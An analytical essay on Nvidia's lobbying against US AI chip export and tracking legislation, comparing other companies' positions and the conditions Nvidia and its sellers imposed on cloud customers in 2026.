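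Chipmakers also have a motive that they would not admit publicly, because they profit from chips that are later smuggled. At a profit of $22,500 each, 140,000 chips would have earned about $3.2 billion. The CAIS Action Fund quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". But stopping the smuggling would have cost Nvidia all of that profit only if nobody else had wanted the chips, and in 2024 there were long queues for them. If lawful customers had bought nine-tenths of them, the loss would have been about $320 million. That is still more than enough to pay for a lobbying campaign, though it is small for a company that now takes in over $100 billion a quarter.

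### Is tracking feasible?

In public, the industry has objected more to the practical difficulty of tracking than to kill switches. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Other trade associations wanted years of further review and proof that the technology worked at a global scale. They also pointed out that many data centres are "air-gapped" (cut off from outside networks) and so could not respond to a ping.

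Supporters reply that developers have already built working prototypes on Nvidia's H100, and that a software update would be enough to add the check. They see the demand for proof at a global scale as circular, because nobody can supply it until someone deploys the technology globally. The air-gap objection fails against recent versions of the bill, since an isolated data centre could use audits or attestations. The timing objection is stronger, because a prototype that works on a few H100s does not show that every exporter can check hundreds of thousands of chips in dozens of countries without many false alarms. The June text gives Commerce a year to solve this problem, which may not be enough time.

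Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's own staff had fewer doubts. Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that during technical discussions about the bill, they reacted along the lines of "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. But the account fits a public statement the CAIS Action Fund attributes to Nvidia, which says software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop". If both are accurate, Nvidia could do something that its trade association was telling Congress might be impossible.

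The association speaks for many companies, and some may lack Nvidia's software or engineers. The fixed cost of developing chip tracking would burden small chipmakers more than large ones, so the bill might have given Nvidia an advantage. Nvidia stayed silent while the association argued that the mandate wasn't feasible, which suggests that it cared more about avoiding the mandate than about gaining this advantage.

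Supporters promise more privacy than the bill guarantees. The CAIS Action Fund says that companies would keep the location data and go to the authorities only with credible evidence of diversion. But both the Senate bill and the June text allow Commerce to verify where chips are and to keep a record of each chip's location and current user. The record would not track chips in real time or show what they were computing, but a foreign customer that does not want the US government to know where its chips are could reasonably object.

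The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, warned that tracking could make American chip companies less competitive. Supporters expect tracking to help exports, because officials who can see where chips are should be willing to let more countries buy them. The bill calls for Commerce to recommend looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms, but no one would have to adopt the recommendations. Nvidia would therefore have to comply before knowing whether it would benefit.

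Six companies that specialise in tracking shipments of sensitive technology sided with the supporters in a letter that NBC News reported in June, as quoted in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. They know the subject well but might also win business from the law.

### Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, seven months after Cotton introduced the bill, Nvidia announced its own monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. A company with thousands of GPUs in several countries can use it to see them all on one screen, watch for faulty machines, and check cryptographically that nobody has altered the chips or their software. The software is free and open source, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), so customers can read the code to find out what it collects, which partly answers the worry about spyware.

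The software infers location from server telemetry (the readings that machines send about themselves) and from communication delays, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains. This is essentially the method the bill's supporters had proposed. At launch, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country chips were in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

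Fleet Intelligence supports attestation, a signed report of a chip's identity and condition, only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. That excludes the H100 and H200, which make up much of what Nvidia sold before 2025. The H100 prototypes suggest that older chips can support some kind of location check, but making one that officials would trust may take more work.

Nvidia started Fleet Intelligence as an optional service, and by November 2026 it covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. If all of these were B200s, each about 2.3 times as powerful as an H100, they would equal about 230,000 H100s, or about 1% of the AI computing power that Epoch AI estimates the world had at the end of 2025. The owners who signed up presumably wanted to manage their machines better. Anyone planning to move chips to China would have had good reason to decline, so an optional tool could do little about smuggling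 even if it worked well.

Nvidia gives away software that locates GPUs, which undercuts the claim that tracking is unworkable. This does not show that Nvidia was insincere in opposing mandatory tracking, because the tool is optional and Reber's post defended software features under the user's control. Nvidia would not have built the tool if it disliked all tracking. It may have built it to head off a law or to respond to customers, and the timing fits both explanations equally well.

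The tool was optional, but Nvidia has since decided to require it for neoclouds (a type of cloud company) outside the United States. That makes it harder to maintain the distinction between a user's choice and an outside control.

### Where Nvidia stands now

The CAIS Action Fund points out that Huang once claimed there was "no evidence" of chip diversion. In his written statement to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, he described Fleet Intelligence as technology to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling". Nvidia would not say as much about it a year earlier. Huang added that he had come to recognise that no company could stop smuggling alone, and that industry and government had to work together.

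Huang neither endorsed nor attacked the Chip Security Act in that statement. The partnership he described could mean a law or a voluntary arrangement in which Nvidia runs the checks and shares what it finds.

The company was more specific about remote access to chips. On November 30 it encouraged Congress to pass legislation authorising the Commerce Department's new remote-access rules, and said it was confident that Congress and the administration would set appropriate limits on exports. Nvidia gives up little by supporting that legislation, since the rules already bind it. But Nvidia now sets the terms for its own tracking tool, and the Chip Security Act would let Commerce decide which customers must be tracked, by what method, and with what penalties for failure.

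## Lobbying money and the positions of other companies

AMD joined Nvidia in opposing some of these measures, but two of Nvidia's largest customers wanted the GAIN AI Act to pass. If commercial interest drives lobbying, a company's interests should predict which side it took. Spending totals don't show whether this is true, because US companies must report how much they spend on lobbying but not how they divide it between bills or which side they take.

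### What Nvidia and AMD reported

Nvidia spent very little on federal lobbying until recently. Fortune (2025), citing data from the lobbying tracker OpenSecrets, reported that the company spent $90,000 in 2022 and $500,000 in 2023. In 2025 it spent $4.97 million. Particle News describes that as a nearly eightfold increase, which implies a little over $620,000 for 2024. Nvidia spent $2.54 million in the first half of 2026, about the same rate as in 2025.

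| Quarter | Nvidia's reported spending | Chip policy at the time |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $940,000 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule |
| April–June 2025 | $620,000 | The government bans H20 sales to China and drops the Diffusion Rule; Cotton introduces the Chip Security Act |
| July–September 2025 | $1.9 million | Nvidia regains permission to sell the H20; Banks and Warren propose the GAIN AI Act |
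| October–December 2025 | $1.46 million | Negotiators leave the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill; Trump approves H200 sales |
| January–March 2026 | $1.29 million | A House committee approves the AI OVERWATCH Act |
| April–June 2026 | $1.25 million | Banks and Warren introduce the Senate version |

Nvidia's lobbying spending tripled in the summer of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The GAIN AI Act may be part of the reason, but senators proposed it only in September, and Nvidia was also dealing with the H20 and the Chip Security Act that summer.

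AMD reported spending $1.1 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025 and $1.5 million in the third. Nvidia spent about as much in the same six months, although AMD is a far smaller company. AMD also lobbied on the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories, so some of its spending had little to do with export limits.

Neither company spends much on lobbying for a technology company. Amazon spent $17.89 million in 2025 and Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $13.10 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. In the second quarter of 2026, even Anthropic spent more than Nvidia, at $1.97 million. Low spending doesn't necessarily mean that a company has little at stake.

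The most recent figures are for July to September 2026. The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts combined spending by Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic at about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the previous quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the previous quarter, but the three companies' own reports total only $4.42 million. The watchdog may have added the amounts in reports that outside lobbying firms file about their clients. Second-quarter figures for Google show a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* gives $3.57 million for Google, while Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives $5.3 million for Alphabet. Comparing totals from different groups is therefore risky.

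### What the forms leave out

Nvidia's lobbying report for the first three months of 2026, NVIDIA (2026), gives a single sum of $1.29 million for five subjects: trade, energy, the workforce, the computer industry and defence. Under trade it lists the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Remote Access Security Act and the 2027 defence bill. The report doesn't show how much Nvidia spent on each bill or whether it was for or against any of them.

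Nvidia could have spent at most about $3.4 million fighting the GAIN AI Act in 2025, less than the $5 million Senator Banks claimed at the December hearing. His figure closely matches the $4.97 million Nvidia spent on all its federal lobbying that year. Nvidia spent about $1.56 million of that total before July, at least two months before Banks proposed the measure. The amount spent fighting the act was probably well below $3.4 million, because Nvidia was also lobbying on the Chip Security Act and other subjects.

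Banks was more accurate in saying that Nvidia had hired dozens of lobbyists. It had 34 in 2025, up from four in 2022, according to *Brian Mast* (Turner, 2026). Nvidia's own report for early 2026 lists only five people, so most of the 34 presumably worked for outside firms.

Huang is not among the five. Executives who spend less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying don't have to register as lobbyists, regardless of whom they meet. In April 2025 Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, that cost $1 million a head. Feng and Allyn (2025) reported for NPR, citing two sources, that the White House then paused planned limits on the H20. Any benefit from the dinner was brief, because the government banned H20 sales to China that same month.

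Huang also met Trump and Republican senators privately in December 2025, the week negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act. He now sits on the president's council of science and technology advisers. The Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence on government, says that Nvidia gave to Trump's inauguration fund and that Huang donated towards a new White House ballroom. AMD has access too. Mills recounts that its chief executive, Lisa Su, joined Huang at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, a week before news broke that both companies were lobbying against the defence bill's chip measures.

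Chipmakers also lobby through trade groups. Nvidia belongs to the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which spent $1.82 million on federal lobbying in 2025, the Information Technology Industry Council, which spent $2.88 million, and TechNet, which spent $1.97 million. Together they spent more than Nvidia did, although much of the money went on other subjects. The totals don't show which policies each member wanted. Nvidia's public policy guidelines state that belonging to an association, or even sitting on its board, doesn't mean the company agrees with it on any issue.

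In November 2026, after Huang's resignation, the senior Democrats on two congressional committees opened an investigation into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. More details of those dealings may therefore become public.

### The campaign at the Semiconductor Industry Association

Nvidia has an executive on the SIA's board. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (December 1, 2026) reports that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped run a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's sales to China. He did part of this work by helping to direct lobbying through the SIA.

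The SIA cannot have spent most of that money, since its record was the $1.82 million it spent in 2025. Adding Nvidia's $4.97 million brings the total to about $6.8 million. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, points out that the filings don't account for the other $3.7 million. CBS may also have counted part of 2026. Including Nvidia's spending in the first half of that year and the SIA's in the first quarter would bring the sum to about $9.8 million, and the SIA's second-quarter spending might account for much of the rest. Or CBS may have added payments to outside firms, some of which the two organisations' totals already include. Either way, the sum would include lobbying on energy, the workforce and other matters unrelated to China.

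Public records support the spending totals, but CBS's account of Teter's influence relies mostly on unnamed sources. Three sources said he spoke several times a day to senior officials, including Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. One former SIA official said Teter co-opted the association to fight stricter controls on sales to China, and a former industry group official called him an "aggressive attack dog". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who spoke on the record, said only that the association had been a vocal advocate of looser controls.

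Former colleagues may know how the SIA reached its decisions, but they may also have grudges. The SIA probably didn't need much persuading, since many of its members sell to China, and it attacked the Diffusion Rule as soon as the Biden administration announced it. But if the sources are even partly right, Nvidia helped shape the SIA's opposition, so that opposition isn't independent evidence of what other chipmakers wanted.

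### Who took which side

In the table below, "against" includes asking for a weaker version. A company marked "unknown" may still have a position, since it can lobby privately or let a trade group lobby for it.

| Company or group | AI Diffusion Rule | GAIN AI Act | AI OVERWATCH Act | Chip Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| AMD | Unknown | Unknown | Against | Against |
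| Intel | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| SIA | Against | Unknown | Unknown | Against |
| Oracle | Against | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Microsoft | Against | For | Unknown | Unknown |
| Amazon | Unknown | For | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic | For | Lobbied on it, side not disclosed | Unknown | Unknown |

If commercial interest explains the lobbying, companies that sell chips abroad should oppose limits on those sales, and so far they have. Nvidia, AMD and the SIA oppose every measure on which their position is known. Nvidia and AMD lobbied against the same parts of the 2027 defence bill, as would be expected of two companies with the same kind of business.

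The prediction for buyers is that they will support rules that give them priority for chips and oppose rules that limit where they can use them. Microsoft opposed the Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how much of its computing power it could put abroad. It supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have put it ahead of Chinese buyers and, in the revised version, made it easier to send chips to most other countries. Oracle, which also rents out computing power, opposed the Diffusion Rule too.

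Amazon and Microsoft design their own chips, which could have given them a reason to side with Nvidia. But in 2025 they used those chips mainly in their own data centres, so a condition on selling chips to China would have cost them little. Amazon had a small reason to oppose the GAIN AI Act, because more Nvidia chips for American customers would mean more competition for its Trainium chips. It backed the bill anyway, which suggests it was thinking more as a buyer of chips than as a designer of them.

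Priority was of little use to either company at the time, though, because both said they were shorter of power than of chips. They may have wanted to protect themselves against a later chip shortage, or to disadvantage the Chinese cloud companies that compete with them abroad. Supporting a bill that binds somebody else also requires little sacrifice, so even a small benefit could have been enough.

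### Interest or sincere belief?

Companies may disagree about national security. Someone could reasonably want the United States to sell chips freely to Poland and Mexico but put China last, and would then oppose the Diffusion Rule and support the GAIN AI Act, as Microsoft did. Huang may sincerely believe that keeping American chips out of China mainly helps Huawei. Mills cites a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market will fall from about 40% in 2025 to about 8% by the end of 2026, while Huawei's reaches about 50%. The forecast fits Huang's argument, although the Chinese government is also steering buyers towards domestic chips and might have done so without any American limits.

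Anthropic's position seems the most likely to be sincere. It publicly supported the Diffusion Rule in April 2025 and asked BIS to reduce how much computing power buyers in the middle group could import without a licence. Its leaders have long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, and they regard Chinese access to chips as one of them. But Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers and sells no chips, so limits on chip exports hold back its rivals and do little harm to its own business.

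To separate belief from interest, we would need a company that took a position against its own interest, and none of the six companies with known positions has clearly done so. If belief had nothing to do with interest, and each company had an even chance of taking the side that suited it, the chance of all six doing so would be 1 in 64. That figure overstates the evidence for a link between interest and position, because it is easy to find an interest that fits a position once the position is known. It also leaves out the possibility that interests shape beliefs. Executives who have spent years selling chips in China may sincerely come to believe that doing so is good for America.

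A company's commercial position is still the better guide to what it will do next, since it accounts for Microsoft's two stances and Nvidia's four without any information about what their executives privately think. Google would be a harder test because it buys Nvidia's chips, rents out computing power and sells its own TPUs. These interests conflict, so Google's stance on the GAIN AI Act would reveal more about its priorities than Nvidia's does. Intel would also be informative because it sells many ordinary processors in China but few AI chips, so measures aimed at AI chips should matter less to it than to AMD.

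### How typical is Nvidia?

Nvidia's conduct is a reasonable guide to AMD's, at least on export limits, because both earn their money by selling chips to other companies and both want to keep selling to China. AMD might be even less willing to set strict terms for its customers, because it is trying to win customers from a much larger competitor. Nvidia has most of the market for AI chips, so its choices would matter a great deal even if no other supplier behaved the same way.

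Lobbying over export limits is a poorer guide to the conditions Amazon and Google would set for buyers. When they can't export a chip, they can usually put it in one of their own data centres and rent it out, so limits on foreign sales are easier for them to accept. Amazon supported one such limit, the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia fought. But the Act would have placed its main duties on Nvidia, so Amazon's support is little evidence that it would impose a costly condition on its own customers.

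## Conditions Nvidia has set for its own customers

To protect its business, Nvidia was restricting what people could do with its chips years before the US government limited their export. In November 2026, news emerged that Nvidia had made new demands of cloud companies about where they keep their chips and whom they rent them to. These demands are the most direct evidence yet of what a chip supplier will ask of its customers. But they are hard to interpret, because they became public in the same few weeks as a new federal rule, a scandal over Huang and the final talks on the defence bill.

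### Restrictions that protected profits

In late 2017 Nvidia changed the licence for its GeForce drivers, the software that lets a computer use a GeForce gaming card. The new terms barred using the drivers in data centres, except for blockchain processing (the calculations behind cryptocurrencies). A top GeForce card then cost about $700, and for some AI work it was good enough. A V100, Nvidia's best data-centre chip, cost more than ten times as much. Nvidia explained that it had not designed gaming cards to run around the clock in crowded racks. That was true, but cloud companies could have judged the risk for themselves. The ban also steered them towards the expensive chips, which is probably why Nvidia wanted it.

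Nvidia has no sales contract with someone who buys a card from a shop. But the card is nearly useless without Nvidia's driver, so the company can set conditions in the driver's licence, even for users who get the card after several sales. It can also choose when to enforce those conditions. Nvidia said at the time that it did not intend to stop researchers who used gaming cards on a small scale.

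In 2021 cryptocurrency miners were buying up gaming cards, so Nvidia made the GeForce RTX 3060 recognise the calculation used to mine Ethereum and run it at about half speed. It announced the limit and offered miners a separate line of processors. A month later it accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit, and within about a year miners had software that could bypass it on other cards too.

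This episode weakens the case against built-in controls that Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, made in 2025. The mining limit slowed down cards that people had paid for and were using legally when they did something Nvidia didn't want. It was not a kill switch, since nobody could trigger it from outside, but Nvidia was therefore willing to check what its customers were computing when that kept cards available for gamers. Telling a dangerous training run from a harmless one would be far harder than detecting Ethereum mining, which is easy to spot because it repeats one known calculation.

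When AI chips ran short in 2023, Nvidia also had to decide which customers to supply first. Huang told investors in February 2024 that the company tried to allocate chips fairly and to avoid sending them to data centres that were not ready to use them. This was a mild condition, and it suited Nvidia, since a customer with idle chips has little reason to order more. Some of Nvidia's rivals have suggested that customers fear waiting longer for Nvidia's chips if they buy from a competitor. Nvidia says customers can choose whatever suits them best.

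No law required Nvidia to set these conditions. It can evidently set conditions for buyers, and for users it never sold to, when it gains by doing so.

### The 51% rule

On November 3, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had told cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. Stan's summary, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (2026), attributes the account to five people familiar with the matter. The rule applied only to new contracts, and Nvidia had never set such a limit before. Its sales staff and regional teams told customers about the rule verbally. A Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *Nvidia зобов'язала дата-центри продавати щонайменше 51% послуг не китайським клієнтам* (2026), adds that they had done this worldwide over the previous few months. Nvidia had therefore begun imposing the limit before Huang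 resigned in mid-November and before the government issued its own rule on renting to Chinese companies.

At that point US law had few rules on renting chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A cloud company in Malaysia could therefore let a Chinese developer use chips that nobody could have shipped to China without a licence. For sales, however, BIS reminded exporters in guidance of May 31, 2026 that they needed a licence for advanced chips meant for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips were going elsewhere.

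No law required the 51% rule, but Nvidia could expect one. The Remote Access Security Act was before Congress, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described the government's own rule, then unreleased, as nearly finished. A cloud company that rented most of its chips to Chinese developers stood to lose most of its income when the rule took effect. Nvidia had a commercial reason to worry about this because it backs the financing of some data centres, and a data centre without tenants can't pay its debts.

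Because the rule was unwritten, Nvidia could waive it for an important customer without anyone outside noticing, and Chinese officials had no document to object to. When the news agency AFP asked about the report, Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it, saying instead that American AI infrastructure had to win worldwide. Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said she was not aware of the report and hoped that companies from every country would get fair treatment.

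Accounts of the rule also differ on what the percentage measures. The *Financial Times* described a share of services. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, calls it a revenue threshold, and a later report describes a limit on the share of a customer's GPUs. These measures could give different results for the same company, for instance if its Chinese tenants rented the newest chips at the highest prices. Udinmwen also quotes a complaint that the rule "will definitely hurt business". If so, most of the loss fell on the cloud companies, because Nvidia could sell to someone else while chips were scarce.

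### Tracking as the price of partner status

Three days later, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia would have to register with Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring software, to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (2026) explains the requirement as a way for Nvidia to see where its chips are, while Washington was growing more frustrated by smuggling through the region.

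The requirement was mild, since a company that refused would lose a title but keep its supply of chips. It would also have missed anyone who didn't want the title, such as smugglers, who have good reason to avoid the monitoring that comes with it. But customers had until then been free to ignore the software, and the requirement made it a condition of the title.

No law required this either, although the Chip Security Act was before Congress. Partners might also benefit, because proof that their chips had not moved could make officials more willing to approve the next shipment.

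### The government's rule on remote access

On November 15, 2026, BIS announced the rule that the industry had been expecting, and it took effect on November 19. Unusually, BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed it to act. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal over Huang. The scandal may have sped up the rule but can't have been its only cause, since both Wiley and The Information describe the rule as long awaited.

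The rule works through the sale of chips. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

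At $30,000 each, these would cost about $23 million. A data centre would reach the threshold with around 333 Blackwell B200s, at about 36,000 TPP each.

That is far too little to train a frontier model, but it is enough for serious work. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, an export version of the H100 with the same processing speed. On 760 chips, the same training would take about five months.

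Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes several features that make the rule hard to avoid. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share resources and divide work between them. The rule also applies after the first sale, so a data centre that bought chips to serve Japanese customers needs a licence if it later wants to rent most of them to a Chinese customer, even if it bought the chips second-hand. American chips inside foreign-made servers are covered too.

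A Chinese company could still avoid the condition by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected cloud companies, none of which would cross the threshold. It would struggle to train one large model that way, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly. But it could use all ten to run finished models for its customers.

Data centres already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also contains contestable assertions about whether some of those arrangements were legal. Nvidia and its customers therefore had reason to fear penalties for past deals as well as limits on new ones.

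### How Nvidia's limit compares with the government's

Nvidia's 51% rule limits the share of a cloud company's business that can be Chinese, while the government's rule limits the amount. Which rule is stricter depends on the company's size.

A small cloud company that rents 600 of its 1,000 H100s to Chinese companies is below the government's licence threshold, but it breaks Nvidia's rule because it rents them 60% of its chips. A company with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 to Chinese customers and still satisfy Nvidia, although that is more than six times the government's threshold. The two limits are equal for a company with about 1,550 H100s, since 49% of 1,550 is 760. These figures treat Nvidia's percentage as a share of chips. Chinese AI developers want large clusters, so they probably rent most of their computing power from companies well above that size, for which Nvidia's voluntary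 condition was much weaker than the government's threshold.

The 51% rule fits the theory that companies regulate themselves to head off a stricter law. It would have let Nvidia tell officials that it was already acting, while leaving nearly half of each customer's business open to Chinese renters. But Nvidia never announced the rule, which counts against this explanation, though it may have told officials privately. Its main aim may instead have been to make its customers less dependent on a business that Washington was likely to close.

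### Sellers that refuse any Chinese renters

On November 26, a week after the government's rule took effect, CNBC reported that companies selling Nvidia's chips had gone further by telling neoclouds they would not supply GPUs if any of the computing power would go to Chinese companies (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). The report relied on two people familiar with the matter. Nvidia did not immediately respond, and it is unclear whether it had asked the sellers to set this condition.

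The law lets a data centre rent out 760 H100s' worth of computing power without a licence and apply for one to exceed that, so it doesn't require a complete ban. But a seller has trouble predicting whether a customer will stay within the limit, because it would need to know who the customer's tenants are, who owns them, how much each one rents, and whether the customer's sites count as linked, all of which can change after delivery. Refusing anyone with Chinese tenants takes less work than finding out, and is easier to defend if an investigator asks what the seller knew.

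The refusals quickly affected the market. Thousands of B300s, a newer Blackwell chip, went up for sale after the rule took effect, many of them meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. Data centres in Asia began seeking American tenants, and the rental price of a B300 fell by about 7% in a month. Other factors may have contributed to the fall, but its small size suggests that other tenants wanted most of the chips that Chinese companies could no longer rent, and so that cloud companies' losses were moderate. Nvidia may also lose sales, because every unused chip that someone resells competes with a new one.

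The sellers' ban is the strictest condition of the period, and it clearly depends on the law. Nobody reported such a ban before November 19. The ban shows that companies in the supply chain will turn away customers when a sale could get them into legal trouble, and will turn away more than the law requires.

### The announcement of November 30

Nvidia announced its own measures on November 30, a week after Huang returned as chief executive. It will now require all neoclouds based outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It said the software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, so the results are partly meant for the government. Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips were still there.

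This condition is firmer than the one for partner status because it covers every foreign neocloud, including those that don't want to be partners. How firm it will be in practice depends on details missing from the announcement's passage on Fleet Intelligence: when the requirement starts, whether it covers chips Nvidia had already delivered, and what happens to a customer that refuses. Older chips pose a particular problem because the software can produce signed reports only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

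Nvidia also promised to implement the government's remote-access rules worldwide. This promise adds little, since the rules already apply to covered chips anywhere in the world.

At least one seller welcomed the tracking requirement. Richard Rudometkin works for International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems and has its Asian hub in Malaysia. He told Martin he worried that the government's rules would vilify a whole region and burden honest customers who had already passed background checks. But if promising to install Fleet Intelligence would help his customers get approval for GPUs, he said, "by all means, we're going to do it."

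His answer shows how a condition on buyers can increase the seller's sales. If officials trust tracked chips more, an exporter that requires tracking will get more licences approved. Nvidia might sell more chips in Malaysia with the requirement than without it, at least while BIS requires a licence for exports there. In countries where Nvidia needs no licence, tracking would only be a burden.

Nvidia also announced changes to its own organisation. It is considering outside candidates for the new post of chief compliance officer, who will report to both the chief executive and the board. A new vice president for global intelligence will lead a team of people who have worked in government, which Martin says will assess the national security risk of products, services and customers. The chief security officer will now report directly to Huang. The board had already set up a committee to oversee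 national security and export controls.

These posts affect whether anyone enforces the conditions that bind buyers. A salesperson with a target to meet will find it hard to turn down a large order from a questionable customer. A compliance officer with a direct line to the board could refuse it even if the chief executive wanted the sale. One of Nvidia's largest problems in November was a customer with a personal connection to the chief executive.

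### Megaspeed and the limits of earlier screening

Nvidia was already screening its customers. In his December 3 statement to the Senate, Huang described a global team that evaluates possible sales, investigates buyers and looks for warning signs. Senators asked about Huang's links to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. The Megaspeed case is evidence of how well the screening worked, though many of the facts are still in dispute.

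US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled GPUs into China. *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Blackwell chips turned up in late November at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. A headline in The Information alleges that her ties to Jensen Huang enabled more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The data centre's link to Alice Huang does not establish that the chips came through Megaspeed.

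When suspicions about Megaspeed became public in October 2025, Nvidia said that its staff had visited several of the company's sites and had no reason to believe that anyone had diverted chips. Such a visit can confirm that chips are in the building that day, but it is much weaker evidence of where they will be the following month, or of what is happening at sites the inspectors don't know exist.

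Jensen Huang's account became more cautious within two days. In a statement to two House committees on December 1, he wrote that Megaspeed had not diverted chips "to the best of my knowledge". On December 3, he told the Senate that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, but that recent reports had raised more questions and he wanted to find the answers. Nvidia is still investigating.

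His general denial, that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, also covers only what Nvidia believed about its own customers. End users are often several sales or rentals away, so the person who diverts a chip may never have dealt with Nvidia. The denial could therefore be true even if smugglers had taken a great many chips to China.

In 2026, prosecutors charged several senior employees of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers into China. If the charges are right, the servers were diverted before they reached any legitimate data centre. Monitoring software would not have helped, because it reports only from machines whose owners have installed it. Nvidia might notice that a server had failed to report, but only if it kept a list of every chip and knew where each one was due to go.

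Fleet Intelligence would have been more useful with Megaspeed, the kind of foreign neocloud that must now install it. Nvidia would be harder to fool if it received regular reports from each GPU than if it relied on occasional visits. It was therefore responding to a real gap in its screening. But Nvidia had offered the software since December 2025 and had known about the suspicions for more than a year, and it made the software compulsory only in the week that Congress questioned Huang.

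### Law, pressure and profit

The table sets out what lay behind each condition. The dates for 2026 are those on which it became public.

| Condition | Date | Did law require it? | Was a law threatened? | Commercial reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No GeForce drivers in data centres | Late 2017 | No | No | Protected sales of more expensive chips |
| Slower Ethereum mining on gaming cards | February 2021 | No | No | Kept cards available for gamers |
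| At least 51% non-Chinese business | November 3, 2026 | No | Yes, on remote access | Made customers less vulnerable to a ban |
| Fleet Intelligence for partner status in Southeast Asia | November 6, 2026 | No | Yes, on tracking | Might help partners get chips approved |
| No Chinese renters at all (set by sellers) | November 26, 2026 | Only above 12 million TPP without a licence | Already in force | Avoided penalties and the cost of checking |
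| Remote-access rules applied worldwide | November 30, 2026 | Yes | Already in force | Kept the right to export |
| Fleet Intelligence for all non-US neoclouds | November 30, 2026 | No | Yes, on tracking | Might keep foreign markets open |

Nvidia adopted the two earliest restrictions voluntarily, and both made it money. Every condition from 2026 either followed a law or came while one was pending. Pressure from Congress was greatest at the end of November. Nvidia made its announcement the day before Huang's closed-door interview with the House committees and three days before the Senate hearing, while congressional leaders were settling the chip measures in the defence bill.

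Nvidia campaigned against compulsory tracking but now requires it of its own customers, a real change of position that counts in its favour. The change makes it hard to believe that Nvidia objected to tracking as such. Its opposition to the Chip Security Act makes more sense as resistance to government control, or as an effort to protect sales that tracking might put at risk. The 51% rule also counts in Nvidia's favour, because the company began to impose it before the worst of the scandal and, for small cloud companies, set a stricter limit than the government later did.

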